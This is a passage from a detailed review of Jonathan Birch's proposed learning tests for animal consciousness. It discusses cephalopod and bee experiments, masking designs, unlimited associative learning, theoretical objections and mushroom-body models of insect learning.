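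As with Strang's bumblebees, the improvement may only mean that the animals started later reversals with a weaker preference for the wrong option. This explanation fits the most successful octopus in the 2017 experiment well, since it chose the previously rewarded shape far more often than chance at the start of its first three reversals but had no clear preference at the start of the fourth. Bublitz and colleagues suggest that by then it may not have remembered which shape was currently rewarded.

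For Birch's purposes, the speed of a single reversal matters more than improvement over a series. At 20 trials a session, the octopuses in the table took between 120 and 320 trials to complete their first reversal, more than his limit of about a hundred. Some of Mota and Giurfa's honeybees needed only ten. The comparison is a little unfair, because the octopuses' totals include the 40 trials in which they had to show that they had learned. Travers and colleagues' volunteers only had to stop trusting an arrow, not reach 80%. It would be fairer to check whether each octopus had clearly changed its choices within the first hundred trials after the swap. Octopuses 1 and 4 did complete reversals in 60 trials or fewer, but only after at least five earlier ones.

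### Cuttlefish that wait for better food

Cuttlefish may learn reversals faster than octopuses. Karson, Boal and Hanlon (2003) had cuttlefish find the way out of an arena, then changed which exit was open, and the animals improved over a series of reversals. According to Bublitz and colleagues, one completed eight reversals, and two eventually met the criterion with only one or two errors. But the cuttlefish were escaping from a chamber where they could not settle on the bottom, which is probably a stronger incentive than the piece of prawn offered to octopuses, so the difference may not be due to species.

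Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, tested whether reversal learning is related to self-control. They let six cuttlefish choose between eating one food immediately and waiting for a food they preferred. Each animal's longest wait was between 50 and 130 seconds. In a separate reversal-learning task, the cuttlefish learned that one of two coloured markers meant food, and then that the other one did. Those that waited longer in the first task also learned better in the second.

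This looks like the kind of link between abilities that Birch wants, but it is weak evidence for his cluster, partly because self-control is not on his list. In The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control, like chimps and crows*, the researchers explain that the patient cuttlefish were quicker to learn the first association as well as the reversed one. They may therefore have been better at learning in general, or calmer in the tank, rather than especially good at reversing. With six animals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Two more cuttlefish refused to take part, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*, so the six may not have been typical.

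### From touch to sight

Octopuses can learn with their eyes and with their suckers. Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Cephalopod Behavior*, cite many experiments in which researchers damaged parts of the brain to find the circuits behind visual memory and memory for touch and taste. Most early research tested one sense at a time, so it doesn't show whether an octopus can use one sense to recognise what it learned through another.

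In the pilot study *Plain-Body Octopus's (Callistoctopus aspilosomatis) Learning about Objects*, Kawashima, Yasumuro and Ikeda (2021) trained octopuses to touch a white cross, shown as a solid object, a picture or a video. The octopuses learned with the object and the picture but not with the video. Those that had first learned with the object or the picture could then learn to touch the video. When a screen showed the cross beside a new shape, experience with the solid object led to more correct choices than experience with the picture. The researchers suggest that octopuses use several senses to recognise an object.

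The pilot study does not show transfer from touch to sight. The octopuses could see the solid cross during training, so they could have recognised it on the screen without using anything they had learned by touch. A solid object also looks different from a flat picture as the viewer moves, and this might have made the cross easier to recognise later even if the octopuses had never touched it.

In *Cross-Modal Object Recognition and Reliability Between Visual and Tactile Senses in Octopus*, Kawashima and Ikeda (2025) properly separated sight from touch. Some octopuses learned about a hard object behind a shield, which they could feel but not see. Others learned about a soft object that lost its shape when they touched it, so they could learn its shape only by sight. A third group could see and feel a hard object. In a test with a ball and a cross, the octopuses chose correctly unless they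 had learned by sight alone. Those that had learned by touch recognised the object by sight immediately.

This is the best evidence of cross-modal recognition in a cephalopod, and it resembles Solvi and colleagues' result with bumblebees. It has the same weaknesses, since a single feature such as corners could distinguish a ball from a cross, and the octopuses may already have known how corners look and feel. The octopuses trained by sight did not learn, so the experiment could not show transfer from sight to touch. Their failure is odd, since many octopuses have learned to tell shapes apart by sight. Perhaps an object that changed shape in their arms confused them.

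Two other experiments show octopuses combining senses, which is a different ability. *Evaluation of Visual and Tactile Perception by Plain-Body Octopus (Callistoctopus aspilosomatis)* (Kawashima and Ikeda, 2021) found that octopuses judged model crabs by both look and feel. *Rubber arm illusion in octopus* (Kawashima and Ikeda, 2025) adapted an illusion in which people feel that a rubber hand is their own when they see it stroked in time with their hidden real hand. It concluded that octopuses have a sense of owning their arms. Like the McGurk effect, the illusion requires no learning.

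Cuttlefish can also remember whether they saw or smelled something. In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, Billard and colleagues (2020) trained cuttlefish to choose one panel after seeing prey and another after smelling it. The researchers then presented a new item and offered the panels three hours later. All five cuttlefish chose correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time if each guessed once between two panels.

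This is an impressive memory, but it isn't transfer either. A cuttlefish that smelled a shrimp did not have to recognise it by sight. It may not even have had to remember the smell, because it could have chosen a panel as soon as it smelled the shrimp and remembered only the panel. People often know whether they saw or heard a piece of news, and that knowledge seems to be part of conscious memory. But none of the human experiments behind Birch's list tested whether people can remember which sense a stimulus came through when they perceived it unconsciously.

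### The missing test of trace conditioning

Rivi and colleagues describe learning across a time gap in bees, flies, a moth, a nematode worm and pond snails, but not in any cephalopod, though they don't claim to cover every species. Even the worm can link events that are seconds apart. The snails, which are molluscs like octopuses, can learn to avoid a taste when something unpleasant follows minutes or hours later. Octopuses are likely to manage at least partial trace conditioning, but this still needs to be tested.

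The closest result to trace conditioning comes from the nautilus, a cephalopod that lives in a shell. Experimenters flashed a blue light for half a second and at the same moment released water that smelled of fish. The water took about a second to reach the animal's tentacles, so the light had probably been off for half a second when the smell arrived. After ten pairings, the light alone made the nautiluses extend their tentacles and breathe faster than it did after pairings with plain water. However, the experimenters were not studying trace conditioning, and they did not test a light that stayed on until the smell arrived for comparison. The nautiluses also responded about 30 seconds after the flash, much too late to show that they had learned a one-second interval.

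In sign-tracking experiments, cuttlefish approach or attack a light that regularly comes before food. This shows that they can learn what a signal predicts, but if the light is still on when the food arrives, the experiment tests delay conditioning, not trace conditioning. Schnell and colleagues' waiting task involves a delay, but it tests whether a cuttlefish can hold back. A cuttlefish that can see the food it is waiting for does not have to remember a signal that has ended.

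Memory for what happened, where and when is more relevant. In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, researchers taught cuttlefish that a less preferred prey was available again at one place after one hour, and a preferred prey at another place after three. To choose well, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten, where, and roughly how long ago. This is better evidence that an animal can track elapsed time than most bee experiments provide. But the cuttlefish were not learning that a brief, neutral signal predicts an event, and they might have judged the delay by how hungry they were or how faint the memory had become. Learning to link events a few seconds apart could also rely on quite different brain processes from remembering a meal for three hours.

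A proper test would need little new equipment. Bublitz and colleagues signalled a correct choice by moving a rod up and down in the feeding tube just before the food came, and their octopuses quickly learned what the rod meant. A tester could use the rod as the signal and vary the gap between signal and food across groups, as in the tests proposed for bees and flies. The food would have to stay in a sealed container until the last moment so that the octopuses could not taste it during the gap.

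### Why cephalopods are hard to test

Birch wants to know whether several abilities occur together in the same individuals, but cephalopods rarely live long enough to be tested for all of them. Many octopuses and cuttlefish live for only a year or two, and Bublitz and colleagues worked with each octopus five to seven days a week for about six months to test one ability. Testing one octopus for trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning would require much shorter tasks, because otherwise the animal might be dying of old age by the third.

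Samples are often small, and individuals differ greatly. Researchers often use octopuses caught in the wild and don't know what the animals have already learned. Ponte and colleagues describe temperaments ranging from shy to bold, and a shy octopus may avoid a new object for reasons unrelated to learning. Experimenters should report each animal's results, as Bublitz and colleagues did, because an average from four animals can hide the fact that only one succeeded.

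Accidental cues are hard to judge. Boal (1996) reviewed experiments on octopus learning and complained that readers had accepted some results uncritically and rejected others out of hand. Bublitz and colleagues cite Boal's finding that octopuses did worse when a person lowered and moved the shapes, apparently because the person distracted them. An experimenter in view can therefore make an octopus seem more or less able than it is. Food is another possible source of cues, because octopuses could have followed traces of it in the water when researchers attached it to the correct shape.

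Motivation is the biggest problem in these tests. A common octopus eats many kinds of prey and is seldom short of food in the wild, so a piece of mussel may not be worth much effort. Shocks make octopuses pay attention but can stop them responding. Some researchers use escape as the reward instead, as Hvorecny and colleagues (2007) did when they trained octopuses and cuttlefish in mazes. The black rod in the left-right task shows how much the choice of feedback matters. Bublitz and colleagues call the rod neutral, but some octopuses turned mottled when it appeared, so it may have been mildly unpleasant. Either way, an octopus that fails a test may only need clearer feedback.

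About two thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside its central brain, and the arms can control some movements with little help from it. Ponte and colleagues discuss the suggestion that an octopus has something like a community of minds instead of a single conscious field. Even a tester who doubts this should ask which part of the octopus has learned. If one arm learns to reject a rough ball, the memory might be stored partly in that arm. To check, the tester could offer the ball to another arm. If the second arm had to learn from the beginning, success at touch would be weak evidence about the animal as a whole. The 2025 experiment on touch and sight is helpful here because information from the arms must have reached a part of the nervous system that could also use information from the eyes.

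### Why bees have the better record

The case for consciousness in cephalopods has always rested mainly on evidence other than these tests. Browning and Birch trace the consensus to complex behaviour in general and to growing evidence of pain. Octopuses groom an injured arm and, after an injury, prefer a chamber where they can get pain relief. In 2012 the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness named octopuses among the animals whose nervous systems are complex enough for conscious experience, and European Union law protects cephalopods in laboratories. Ponte and colleagues add that parts of the octopus brain seem to function like the mammalian thalamus and cortex. Much of this evidence depends on similarity to humans or on a theory of what brains need for consciousness, and Birch designed his approach to rely on neither.

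Bees have a better record partly because they are much easier to test. Szyszka and colleagues trained more than 200 honeybees in their main comparison, each in about an hour, using a reflex that is easy to score. Researchers can't do this with octopuses, so the lack of evidence for trace conditioning in cephalopods reflects what has been tried and is no reason to think that octopuses can't learn this way.

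Researchers have tested octopuses on reversal learning and found them slow. An octopus has 500 million neurons according to Ponte and colleagues, and a bee has about one million according to Birch, yet bees usually reverse in fewer trials. Bees may be better suited to the task because the flowers they visit run out of nectar. If so, the test partly measures how closely an experiment resembles an animal's ordinary life, and researchers should try octopuses on a more familiar reversal, such as a den that is no longer safe.

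The evidence from Birch's three abilities alone currently makes a stronger case for consciousness in bees than in octopuses. The New York Declaration, which called consciousness a realistic possibility in both cephalopods and insects, fits that evidence better than the more confident Cambridge Declaration of 2012.

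## Masking the stimulus and checking that the abilities go together

Even if bumblebees passed all three tests, a critic could doubt that consciousness had helped them. Birch thinks this doubt would be reasonable, so he wants testers to mask the stimulus and see whether the three abilities fail together while simpler learning still works.

Besides distracting tasks, backward masking and flash suppression, he suggests trying the attentional blink, in which people miss a target because it follows too soon after another one.

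### How the mask and the abilities support each other

Birch would treat this pattern as evidence both that the mask worked and that the lost abilities depend on consciousness. That seems circular, because the tester needs a working mask to find out which abilities depend on consciousness, but can't tell whether the mask works without knowing which abilities those are.

If one procedure abolishes three very different kinds of learning and spares two others, the three probably depend on something in common that the procedure disrupts. This inference isn't really circular. If you flip an unlabelled switch in a strange house and three lamps go out while two stay on, you learn both that the three lamps share a circuit and that the switch controls it, without having assumed either.

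The bee experiment wouldn't show that the process shared by trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning is conscious perception. That inference depends on evidence from humans. If the same masking procedure stops people from reporting a stimulus and abolishes the same three abilities in them, consciousness becomes a good explanation of the pattern in bees.

The evidence from people for this argument is incomplete. Clark and Squire disrupted trace conditioning with a distracting task, Travers and colleagues prevented reversal learning with a backward mask, and Palmer and Ramsey used flash suppression to abolish an illusion that involves no learning. These experiments don't show that any one procedure abolishes all three abilities in people. Some of the human evidence also suggests that delay conditioning would fail too. It would make sense to run the whole experiment on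 people before trying it on bees.

### A worked example with bumblebees

A more serious objection is that any disturbance tends to impair performance on harder tasks first. The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how a tester could deal with this objection.

In every task the signal is a coloured light that flashes on and off. For the masked group, a striped pattern appears immediately after each flash. For the unmasked group, the same pattern appears midway between flashes, too late to interfere, so both groups see the same amount of colour and the same stripes. The tester trains separate groups of bees on five tasks:

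- **Delay conditioning:** the colour is still flashing when sugar arrives.
- **Single-sense learning:** the bee links the colour with a shape.
- **Trace conditioning:** the flashing stops three seconds before the sugar, and the bee must respond at about the right time.
- **Rapid reversal:** two colours swap roles, and the bee has 40 trials to adjust. The mask starts only after the swap, so that every bee has a preference to reverse.
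- **Cross-modal learning:** the bee links the colour with an odour.

After training, the tester removes the mask, so that it can't hide what the bees have learned, and counts the bees that respond correctly.

A third group sees a dimmer light without a mask. The tester dims the light until as many bees learn delay conditioning as in the masked group, so that the light is about equally useful to both groups for simple learning.

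Here is a result that would support Birch's hypothesis, as the percentage of bees that learned each task:

| Task | Unmasked | Masked | Dimmer, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay conditioning | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| Single-sense learning | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Trace conditioning | 60 | 10 | 42 |
| Rapid reversal | 55 | 8 | 37 |
| Cross-modal learning | 50 | 6 | 32 |

And here is one that shows only that some tasks are harder than others:

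| Task | Unmasked | Masked | Dimmer, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay conditioning | 95 | 68 | 68 |
| Single-sense learning | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Trace conditioning | 60 | 14 | 14 |
| Rapid reversal | 55 | 12 | 12 |
| Cross-modal learning | 50 | 10 | 10 |

In both experiments, at least half the masked bees learn the first two tasks and very few learn the other three. In the second experiment, however, the mask divides the odds of learning every task by nine. This lowers a 90% success rate (odds of nine to one) to 50%, and a 50% success rate (even odds) to 10%. The dim light reduces the odds by the same amount, so the result gives no reason to think that the mask did more than weaken the signal. Without the dim light for comparison, a tester might take either experiment's result as evidence of consciousness.

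In the first experiment, the mask and the dim light each lower delay conditioning by 5 points. The dim light lowers trace conditioning by 18 points, whereas the mask lowers it by 50. A weaker signal can't easily explain that difference.

The second result wouldn't refute the hypothesis, though, because a light dim enough to match the mask might also be too dim for the bee to perceive consciously. The tester should therefore try several levels of brightness. She could also make trace conditioning the easier task, by using two very different colours for it and two very similar ones for delay conditioning. If the mask still abolished trace conditioning and spared delay conditioning, difficulty would be a poor explanation.

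Trace conditioning may also fail under a backward mask for a reason that has little to do with consciousness. *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis* describes a common view that backward masking interrupts the brain feedback that would otherwise strengthen the signal. This interruption would hinder a bee that needs some trace of the colour to last for three seconds. Reversal and cross-modal learning would be better evidence because those tasks needn't involve such a delay.

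Even the first result could have an unconscious cause, such as a form of short-term memory that all three harder tasks rely on. The tester could check this by adding a task that demands a lot of memory but that people can still do when the stimulus is masked. If bees also failed that task under masking, memory would be a better explanation than consciousness.

### Finding a mask that works on an animal

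In the experiments closest to this design, a touch, a flash or a puff of air disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning in bees and flies. These experiments cover two of the five tasks.

Masks designed for people may not work on bees, since researchers have struggled to adapt them even to rats. *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats* notes that changing the interval between target and mask by a few milliseconds alters what people perceive. An interval that works for people may therefore not mask the target for bees.

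Dell, Arabzadeh and Price (2019) point out in *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats* that masking is most apparent with brief, faint targets, which are hard to detect even without a mask. If only 20% of bees can learn trace conditioning from such a target when it is unmasked, the tester has little room to show that a mask reduces learning.

A tester will probably have to try many intervals and patterns before one has any effect. If she tries 20 and reports the one that gives the expected results across all five tasks, those results may be due to chance. Birch's description suggests a safer order, in which the tester first finds a mask that abolishes one ability, say trace conditioning, while sparing delay conditioning. She then fixes every detail of the mask and tries it on reversal and cross-modal learning with new bees. The second step is a real test because she didn't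 choose the mask for its effect on those tasks.

### Whether good learners are good at everything

Birch also expects the abilities to go together across individuals, so a bee that is good at one should tend to be good at the others. *Evidence of cognitive specialization in an insect* (Finke, Baracchi and colleagues, 2021) looked for this consistency in free-flying honeybees.

Seventeen bees learned to tell apart a different pair of black patterns on each of three days. Those that did well on one day tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.70. Another 18 bees learned a pair of patterns and a more abstract distinction, whether two objects lay one above the other or side by side. Their scores on the two tasks were also correlated (0.64). But when 18 more bees learned a pair of patterns and a pair of odours, the correlation was only 0.31, which could easily be due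 to chance. Finke and colleagues conclude that honeybees specialise, with some better at learning what they see and others at learning what they smell.

The evidence for a difference between senses is weaker than these correlations suggest. With 18 bees, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7, and the difference between 0.31 and 0.64 could be due to chance. Experiments on bumblebees have given conflicting results.

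Members of the same team then gave honeybees two harder tasks in *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees*. After learning a simple discrimination, the bees had to reverse it. They also learned negative patterning, in which an animal must respond to each of two signals alone but not to both together. For example, lemon means sugar and mint means sugar, but lemon mixed with mint means nothing. Kuklovsky, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees*, repeated one of the four experiments with 30 new bees. The correlations were as follows:

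| Experiment | Simple learning and reversal | Simple learning and patterning | Reversal and patterning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flying, vision | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Free-flying, smell | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Harnessed, vision | – | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Harnessed, smell | – | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Free-flying, vision (2026) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Bees that were good at simple learning tended to be good at both harder tasks, reversal learning and patterning. The two harder abilities also seem to go together slightly, although Kuklovsky and colleagues infer that the tasks rely on distinct mental modules. None of the five correlations between reversal and patterning was statistically significant, but all are positive. Weighted by the number of bees, they average about 0.2, which chance would seldom produce in the 176 bees involved.

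Simple learning ability is enough to explain the correlation between the two harder tasks. If it were the only thing they had in common, that correlation should be roughly the product of each task's correlation with simple learning. For the three experiments with free-flying bees, this predicts correlations of 0.22, 0.28 and 0.38, close to the observed values of 0.25, 0.19 and 0.33 in the table. The calculation is rough, partly because the reversal figures leave out bees that failed the first discrimination, but it gives no sign of a further process that makes some bees better at both tasks.

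This is only weak evidence against Birch's prediction about individuals, because the experiments tested just one of his three abilities, and negative patterning isn't on his list. We can also infer little about masking from these results. The three abilities could all depend on conscious perception, and so fail together when the stimulus is masked, even if the differences between healthy bees came mostly from sight, smell and appetite.

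### Unlimited associative learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka group the abilities differently. They developed the idea of unlimited associative learning, which Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define by five features:

1. The animal can learn about compound stimuli, such as a black and yellow object that buzzes.
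2. It can learn about stimuli that are new to it and trigger no reflex.
3. It can build chains. Having learned that blue means sugar, it can learn that a lemon scent means blue, and so respond to lemon. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning.
4. It can do trace conditioning.
5. It can quickly change the value it gives to a stimulus or an action, for example when a food source acquires a predator.

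An animal with all five abilities could learn far more associations than it has time to form in one lifetime, which is why they call the learning unlimited. Their list and Birch's both include trace conditioning and, roughly, reversal learning. Theirs doesn't require cross-modal learning, because the parts of a compound stimulus may all come from one sense.

Birch and colleagues also make a bolder claim than the facilitation hypothesis. They list eight capacities that they think most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living animal:

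- broadcasting information widely in the brain
- binding features into objects
- selective attention
- representing the world and the body
- integrating information over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
- agency in a body
- telling self from other

They argue that unlimited associative learning needs all eight. For instance, an animal can't learn about a black and yellow buzzing object without binding its colors and sound together. So an animal that can learn in this way should be conscious, though one that can't may be conscious too.

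The bolder claim is easier to refute because they predict that people will never show these kinds of learning with a stimulus they don't consciously perceive, and that people with blindsight won't show them in the blind part of their visual field. One solid case of unconscious trace conditioning would refute this claim, but not the facilitation hypothesis. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, notes that people can learn a surprising amount about stimuli they don't consciously perceive. The people who linked tones with smells in their sleep are a possible counterexample, unless they were briefly conscious and forgot.

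The five features are also supposed to form a natural cluster. Birch and colleagues predict that they will develop together, evolve together and be impaired together by brain damage. The honeybee experiments are more relevant to these five features than to Birch's cluster, because negative patterning requires an animal to treat a compound as different from its parts and reversal requires it to revalue a stimulus. Finke and colleagues note that honeybees need their mushroom bodies for negative patterning with odours, as they seem to for reversal. That fits the prediction about brain damage, although healthy bees that are good at one task are only slightly more likely to be good at the other.

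Ginsburg and Jablonka suspect that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have all of these abilities. The evidence comes from separate experiments on different abilities. As of 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no test, even in rats, that combined them, such as second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli.

### Whether the approach depends on a theory after all

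Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, objects that the approach is in fact theory-heavy. Even a test described without mentioning any theory is neutral only if rival theories agree that passing it is evidence of consciousness, and Gottlieb argues that most of them don't.

Gottlieb argues that trace conditioning is evidence of consciousness only if one helps to explain the other. For example, a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills will almost certainly not become pregnant, but the pills are not evidence of that, because they have nothing to do with why he doesn't. On Birch and colleagues' account, trace conditioning needs attention and access to a global workspace, so it has an explanatory connection to consciousness only on theories that link consciousness with such access.

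By Gottlieb's count, few theories tie consciousness to information being available for a range of uses. Global workspace theory does, and so do some close relatives. Recurrent processing theory doesn't, because it holds that seeing becomes conscious when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, even if the information isn't available for other uses. On many higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state. To be conscious on those theories, a fruit fly that passed Grover and colleagues' test would still need some concept of itself, and Gottlieb sees no evidence that it has one.

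Birch and colleagues had already accepted that their list conflicts with higher-order theories. They reply that supporters of those theories have no convincing evidence that consciousness needs higher-order representation. They may be right, but they are then arguing against a theory, and the theory-light approach was supposed to avoid taking sides.

Birch has a better answer on recurrent processing theory. In 2020 he suggested that a conscious process could help learning by supplying richer information to later stages, even if consciousness doesn't depend on those stages. Gottlieb replies that on this theory consciousness and access can each occur without the other, so neither can explain the other. This doesn't follow, since smoking explains many cases of lung cancer even though some smokers never get it and some people who get it never smoked.

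Gottlieb's argument is strongest against unlimited associative learning, where the case for each ability depends on an account of the mechanisms behind it. It is weaker against Birch's original list, which is based on experiments. If people learn better from a stimulus when they consciously perceive it, with everything else the same, supporters of every theory have to explain that result. Gottlieb considers the human evidence weak, and for cross-modal learning it is, but fixing that requires better human experiments rather than a choice of theory.

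Gottlieb also extends the conclusion from trace conditioning to the other abilities, arguing that they share mechanisms. The honeybee results are a reason to be careful about that inference.

Gottlieb credits Bayne and colleagues (2024) with a related worry about how to add up the evidence. If a different theory supported each ability on the list, a tester would have to decide how much each ability counts based on her confidence in the theories. Birch can avoid this only if the human experiments establish each ability separately.

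### Objections to the facilitation hypothesis itself

Some philosophers think consciousness may be an evolutionary by-product with little or no use. Gottlieb notes that it would then be surprising if consciousness helped with so many kinds of learning. This is a reason to doubt that it helps, but it doesn't refute the idea, since by-products can have effects. Careful masking experiments on people could show whether consciousness does help.

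A deeper problem for masking comes from the philosopher Ian Phillips, who argues that people with blindsight have poor conscious vision and are cautious about reporting it. If all apparently unconscious perception is like this, a masked bee either sees the colour faintly but consciously or doesn't see it at all, so the tester never has a case of unconscious perception to compare with conscious perception. The dimmer light can't settle the matter, because people who agree with Phillips could say that masks and low brightness degrade conscious perception in different ways.

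In the blog post *The facilitation hypothesis*, SelfAwarePatterns criticizes Birch for treating consciousness as all or nothing. If consciousness comes in degrees, testers shouldn't expect a mask to switch the three abilities off cleanly. The abilities might instead weaken together as the mask gets stronger, which would be harder to distinguish from the effect of difficulty.

Birch has less to say to critics who think that no evidence about cognition could ever show that an animal is conscious. He replies that they are really objecting to the scientific study of consciousness in general, including in humans. But a critic can, without contradiction, trust people's reports of their experiences and still doubt that a similar pattern of learning in bees indicates consciousness.

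Masking can hide a colour or a sound, but Browning and Birch point out that it has no equivalent for feelings such as pain. Even a clear result like the one in the first table would only be evidence that bees consciously see. It wouldn't show that anything feels good or bad to them, which is what matters most for their welfare.

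## Ruling out simpler explanations with models of the insect brain

Computer models with a few hundred or a few thousand simulated nerve cells can learn that an odour predicts sugar, reverse what they have learned and solve some puzzles that psychologists used to regard as advanced. Most are modelled on the mushroom body, the part of the brain where insects store many learned associations. A sceptic can therefore argue that bees need nothing like consciousness to pass Birch's tests. But the models explain some of the bees' results much better than they explain others, and researchers disagree about what even a perfect model would show.

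### The mushroom body as a learning circuit

Peng and Chittka (2017), in *A Simple Computational Model of the Bee Mushroom Body*, describe the honeybee's odour circuit. Between 800 and 900 projection neurons carry odour signals to about 170,000 Kenyon cells, which connect to about 400 output neurons. Each Kenyon cell takes input from roughly ten projection neurons, apparently at random. In flies, only about 5% of the Kenyon cells respond to any one odour.

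The widening from projection neurons to Kenyon cells separates similar smells. Lemon and lime may activate many of the same projection neurons, but a Kenyon cell fires only when enough of its own ten inputs are active at once, so the two smells activate largely different Kenyon cells. The circuit can then link lemon with sugar without also linking lime with sugar.

Learning happens mainly where Kenyon cells connect to output neurons. Some output neurons promote approach and others promote avoidance, and the insect acts on the balance between them. When sugar or a shock follows an odour, neurons release dopamine (or, in bees, the related chemical octopamine), which weakens the connections that the odour has just activated. Sugar weakens those to avoidance neurons, and a shock weakens those to approach neurons.

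*The cellular architecture of memory modules in Drosophila supports stochastic input integration* describes a detailed model of one fly output neuron that receives input from 948 Kenyon cells. The sparse activity that an odour causes in these cells, a few spikes (brief electrical pulses), was enough to make the simulated neuron fire.

### How a connection can bridge a gap

Ito, Ong and colleagues recorded from 117 Kenyon cells in the moth *Manduca sexta* (*Sparse odor representation and olfactory learning*, 2008). At rest, a cell fired about once every four minutes. During a four-second odour, a responding cell usually fired a single spike, and 72% of the spikes came in the first 0.6 seconds.

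The researchers then trained moths with the same odour pulses and gave them sugar two seconds after the odour began. The Kenyon cells' initial response had ended about 1.2 seconds before the sugar arrived. Even so, 34% of the moths later extended the proboscis to the odour, compared with 6% of moths that had received only sugar.

This was delay conditioning, because the odour was still in the air when the sugar came. But the Kenyon cells had already stopped spiking by then, so some record of the odour must outlast the spikes even in delay conditioning. Trace conditioning only requires that record to last longer. If that is the only difference, the sharp contrast between delay and trace conditioning that Clark and Squire found in people may have no equivalent in this part of an insect's brain.

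The record could be a temporary chemical mark on each connection that the odour has used. Modellers call it a synaptic eligibility trace, and a simple learning rule based on it is:

*Δw = −η D e^(−t/τ)*

Here *Δw* is the change in the strength of a connection, *η* is the learning rate, *D* is the amount of dopamine, *t* is the time since the Kenyon cell fired, and *τ* is the time constant, which sets how fast the mark fades.

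Suppose that *τ* is 5 seconds, an invented figure, and that dopamine arriving immediately would weaken a connection by 0.4, from a starting strength of 1. After a 5-second gap, about 37% of the mark remains, so dopamine weakens the connection by about 0.15, and three pairings reduce its strength to 0.56. After a 15-second gap, only about 5% of the mark remains, and three pairings reduce the strength to 0.94, a change that might be too small to affect behaviour.

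The same figures roughly fit the honeybee results in *Mind the Gap*. Those bees learned when sugar came 6 seconds after a brief odour began, when 30% of the mark would remain, but not after 10 seconds, when 14% would. They also failed when a six-second odour was followed by a gap of 4.5 seconds. If Kenyon cells fire mainly when an odour starts, the mark would have faded for 10.5 seconds before the sugar came, leaving 12%. A bee that needed about 20% of the mark to learn would therefore produce all three results. Flies can learn across a 15-second gap. For 30% of the mark to remain after that gap, *τ* would have to be about 12.5 seconds, assuming that the mark starts to fade when the odour ends.

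A few results are easy to fit with a number chosen for the purpose, and one of the moth experiments doesn't fit. When Ito and colleagues gave moths a half-second odour and started the sugar a quarter of a second after it, only 18% learned. A mark that fades from the start should work best at such short intervals. Perhaps the mark takes a second or so to build up, or perhaps the shorter odour was harder to learn.

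Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, use a fuller version of the rule, which in simplified notation is:

*dw/dt = D̄K − K̄D*

*K* is the activity of the Kenyon cell, *D* is the activity of the dopamine neuron, and a bar marks a fading trace of either one. The second term weakens the connection when dopamine arrives soon after the odour. The first term strengthens it when the odour arrives soon after the dopamine, so an odour that follows a shock activates the approach neurons more strongly and becomes attractive. Vogt and colleagues' flies behaved this way with colours.

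### One reversal through two output neurons

The circuit can also reverse a preference. In an example with one approach neuron and one avoidance neuron, the preference for an odour is the strength of its connection to the approach neuron minus the strength of its connection to the avoidance neuron. The numbers are again invented. All connections start at 1. Each pairing with sugar weakens the odour's connection to the avoidance neuron by 0.2, and each pairing with bitter quinine weakens its connection to the approach neuron by the same amount. Lemon is first paired with sugar and mint with quinine, and then they swap.

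| Stage | Lemon to approach | Lemon to avoidance | Preference for lemon | Preference for mint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 pairings of each odour | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 pairings after the swap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 pairings after the swap | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

This imaginary circuit reverses within five trials of each odour, well under Birch's limit of about a hundred, but it cannot then reverse again. If lemon brings sugar again, the circuit can weaken lemon's last connection to avoidance, but this can only bring the preference back up to zero. The group of honeybees that Mota and Giurfa tested also discriminated less and less over a quick series of reversals. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the bees may have been getting full.

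A circuit that reverses repeatedly has to restore old connections. If each pairing also strengthened the opposing connection by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1, the preference would change sign on the second pairing after every swap. The circuit wouldn't get better with practice, so it doesn't explain the improvement in Strang's bumblebees. That matters little for Birch's test, which needs only one quick reversal.

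### What the published models can do

The earliest model that Dylla and colleagues review, by Drew and Abbott in 2006, assumes that cells keep firing for seconds after a signal ends, at a falling rate, so that some spikes still coincide with the reward. The model can learn across gaps of seconds, but real Kenyon cells fall silent too soon. The assumption suits the fly's ring neurons better, since they stay active after a shape disappears.

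Izhikevich's model uses a chemical mark instead. When one cell fires within about 10 milliseconds before another, the connection between them gains a mark that fades over several seconds. Dopamine released one to three seconds later strengthens any connection that is still marked. Many other connections are marked by chance, but only the rewarded connection is consistently marked before the reward, so it becomes stronger than the others over repeated trials. Cassenaer and Laurent found something similar in locusts, where octopamine applied a second after two cells had fired together changed only the connection between those cells. Nobody had tested longer delays when Dylla and colleagues wrote their 2013 review.

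In a third model, by Yarali and colleagues, the mark is calcium left in the Kenyon cell. The slower the calcium fades, the longer the gap the model can bridge. The recordings available in 2013 neither confirmed nor ruled out that calcium lasts long enough. The model also needs an enzyme that responds to calcium and dopamine together. Rutabaga is the obvious candidate, but Shuai and colleagues found that flies don't need it for trace conditioning. Dylla and colleagues add that some of these models need repeated pairings, whereas bees and flies can learn across a gap in one trial.

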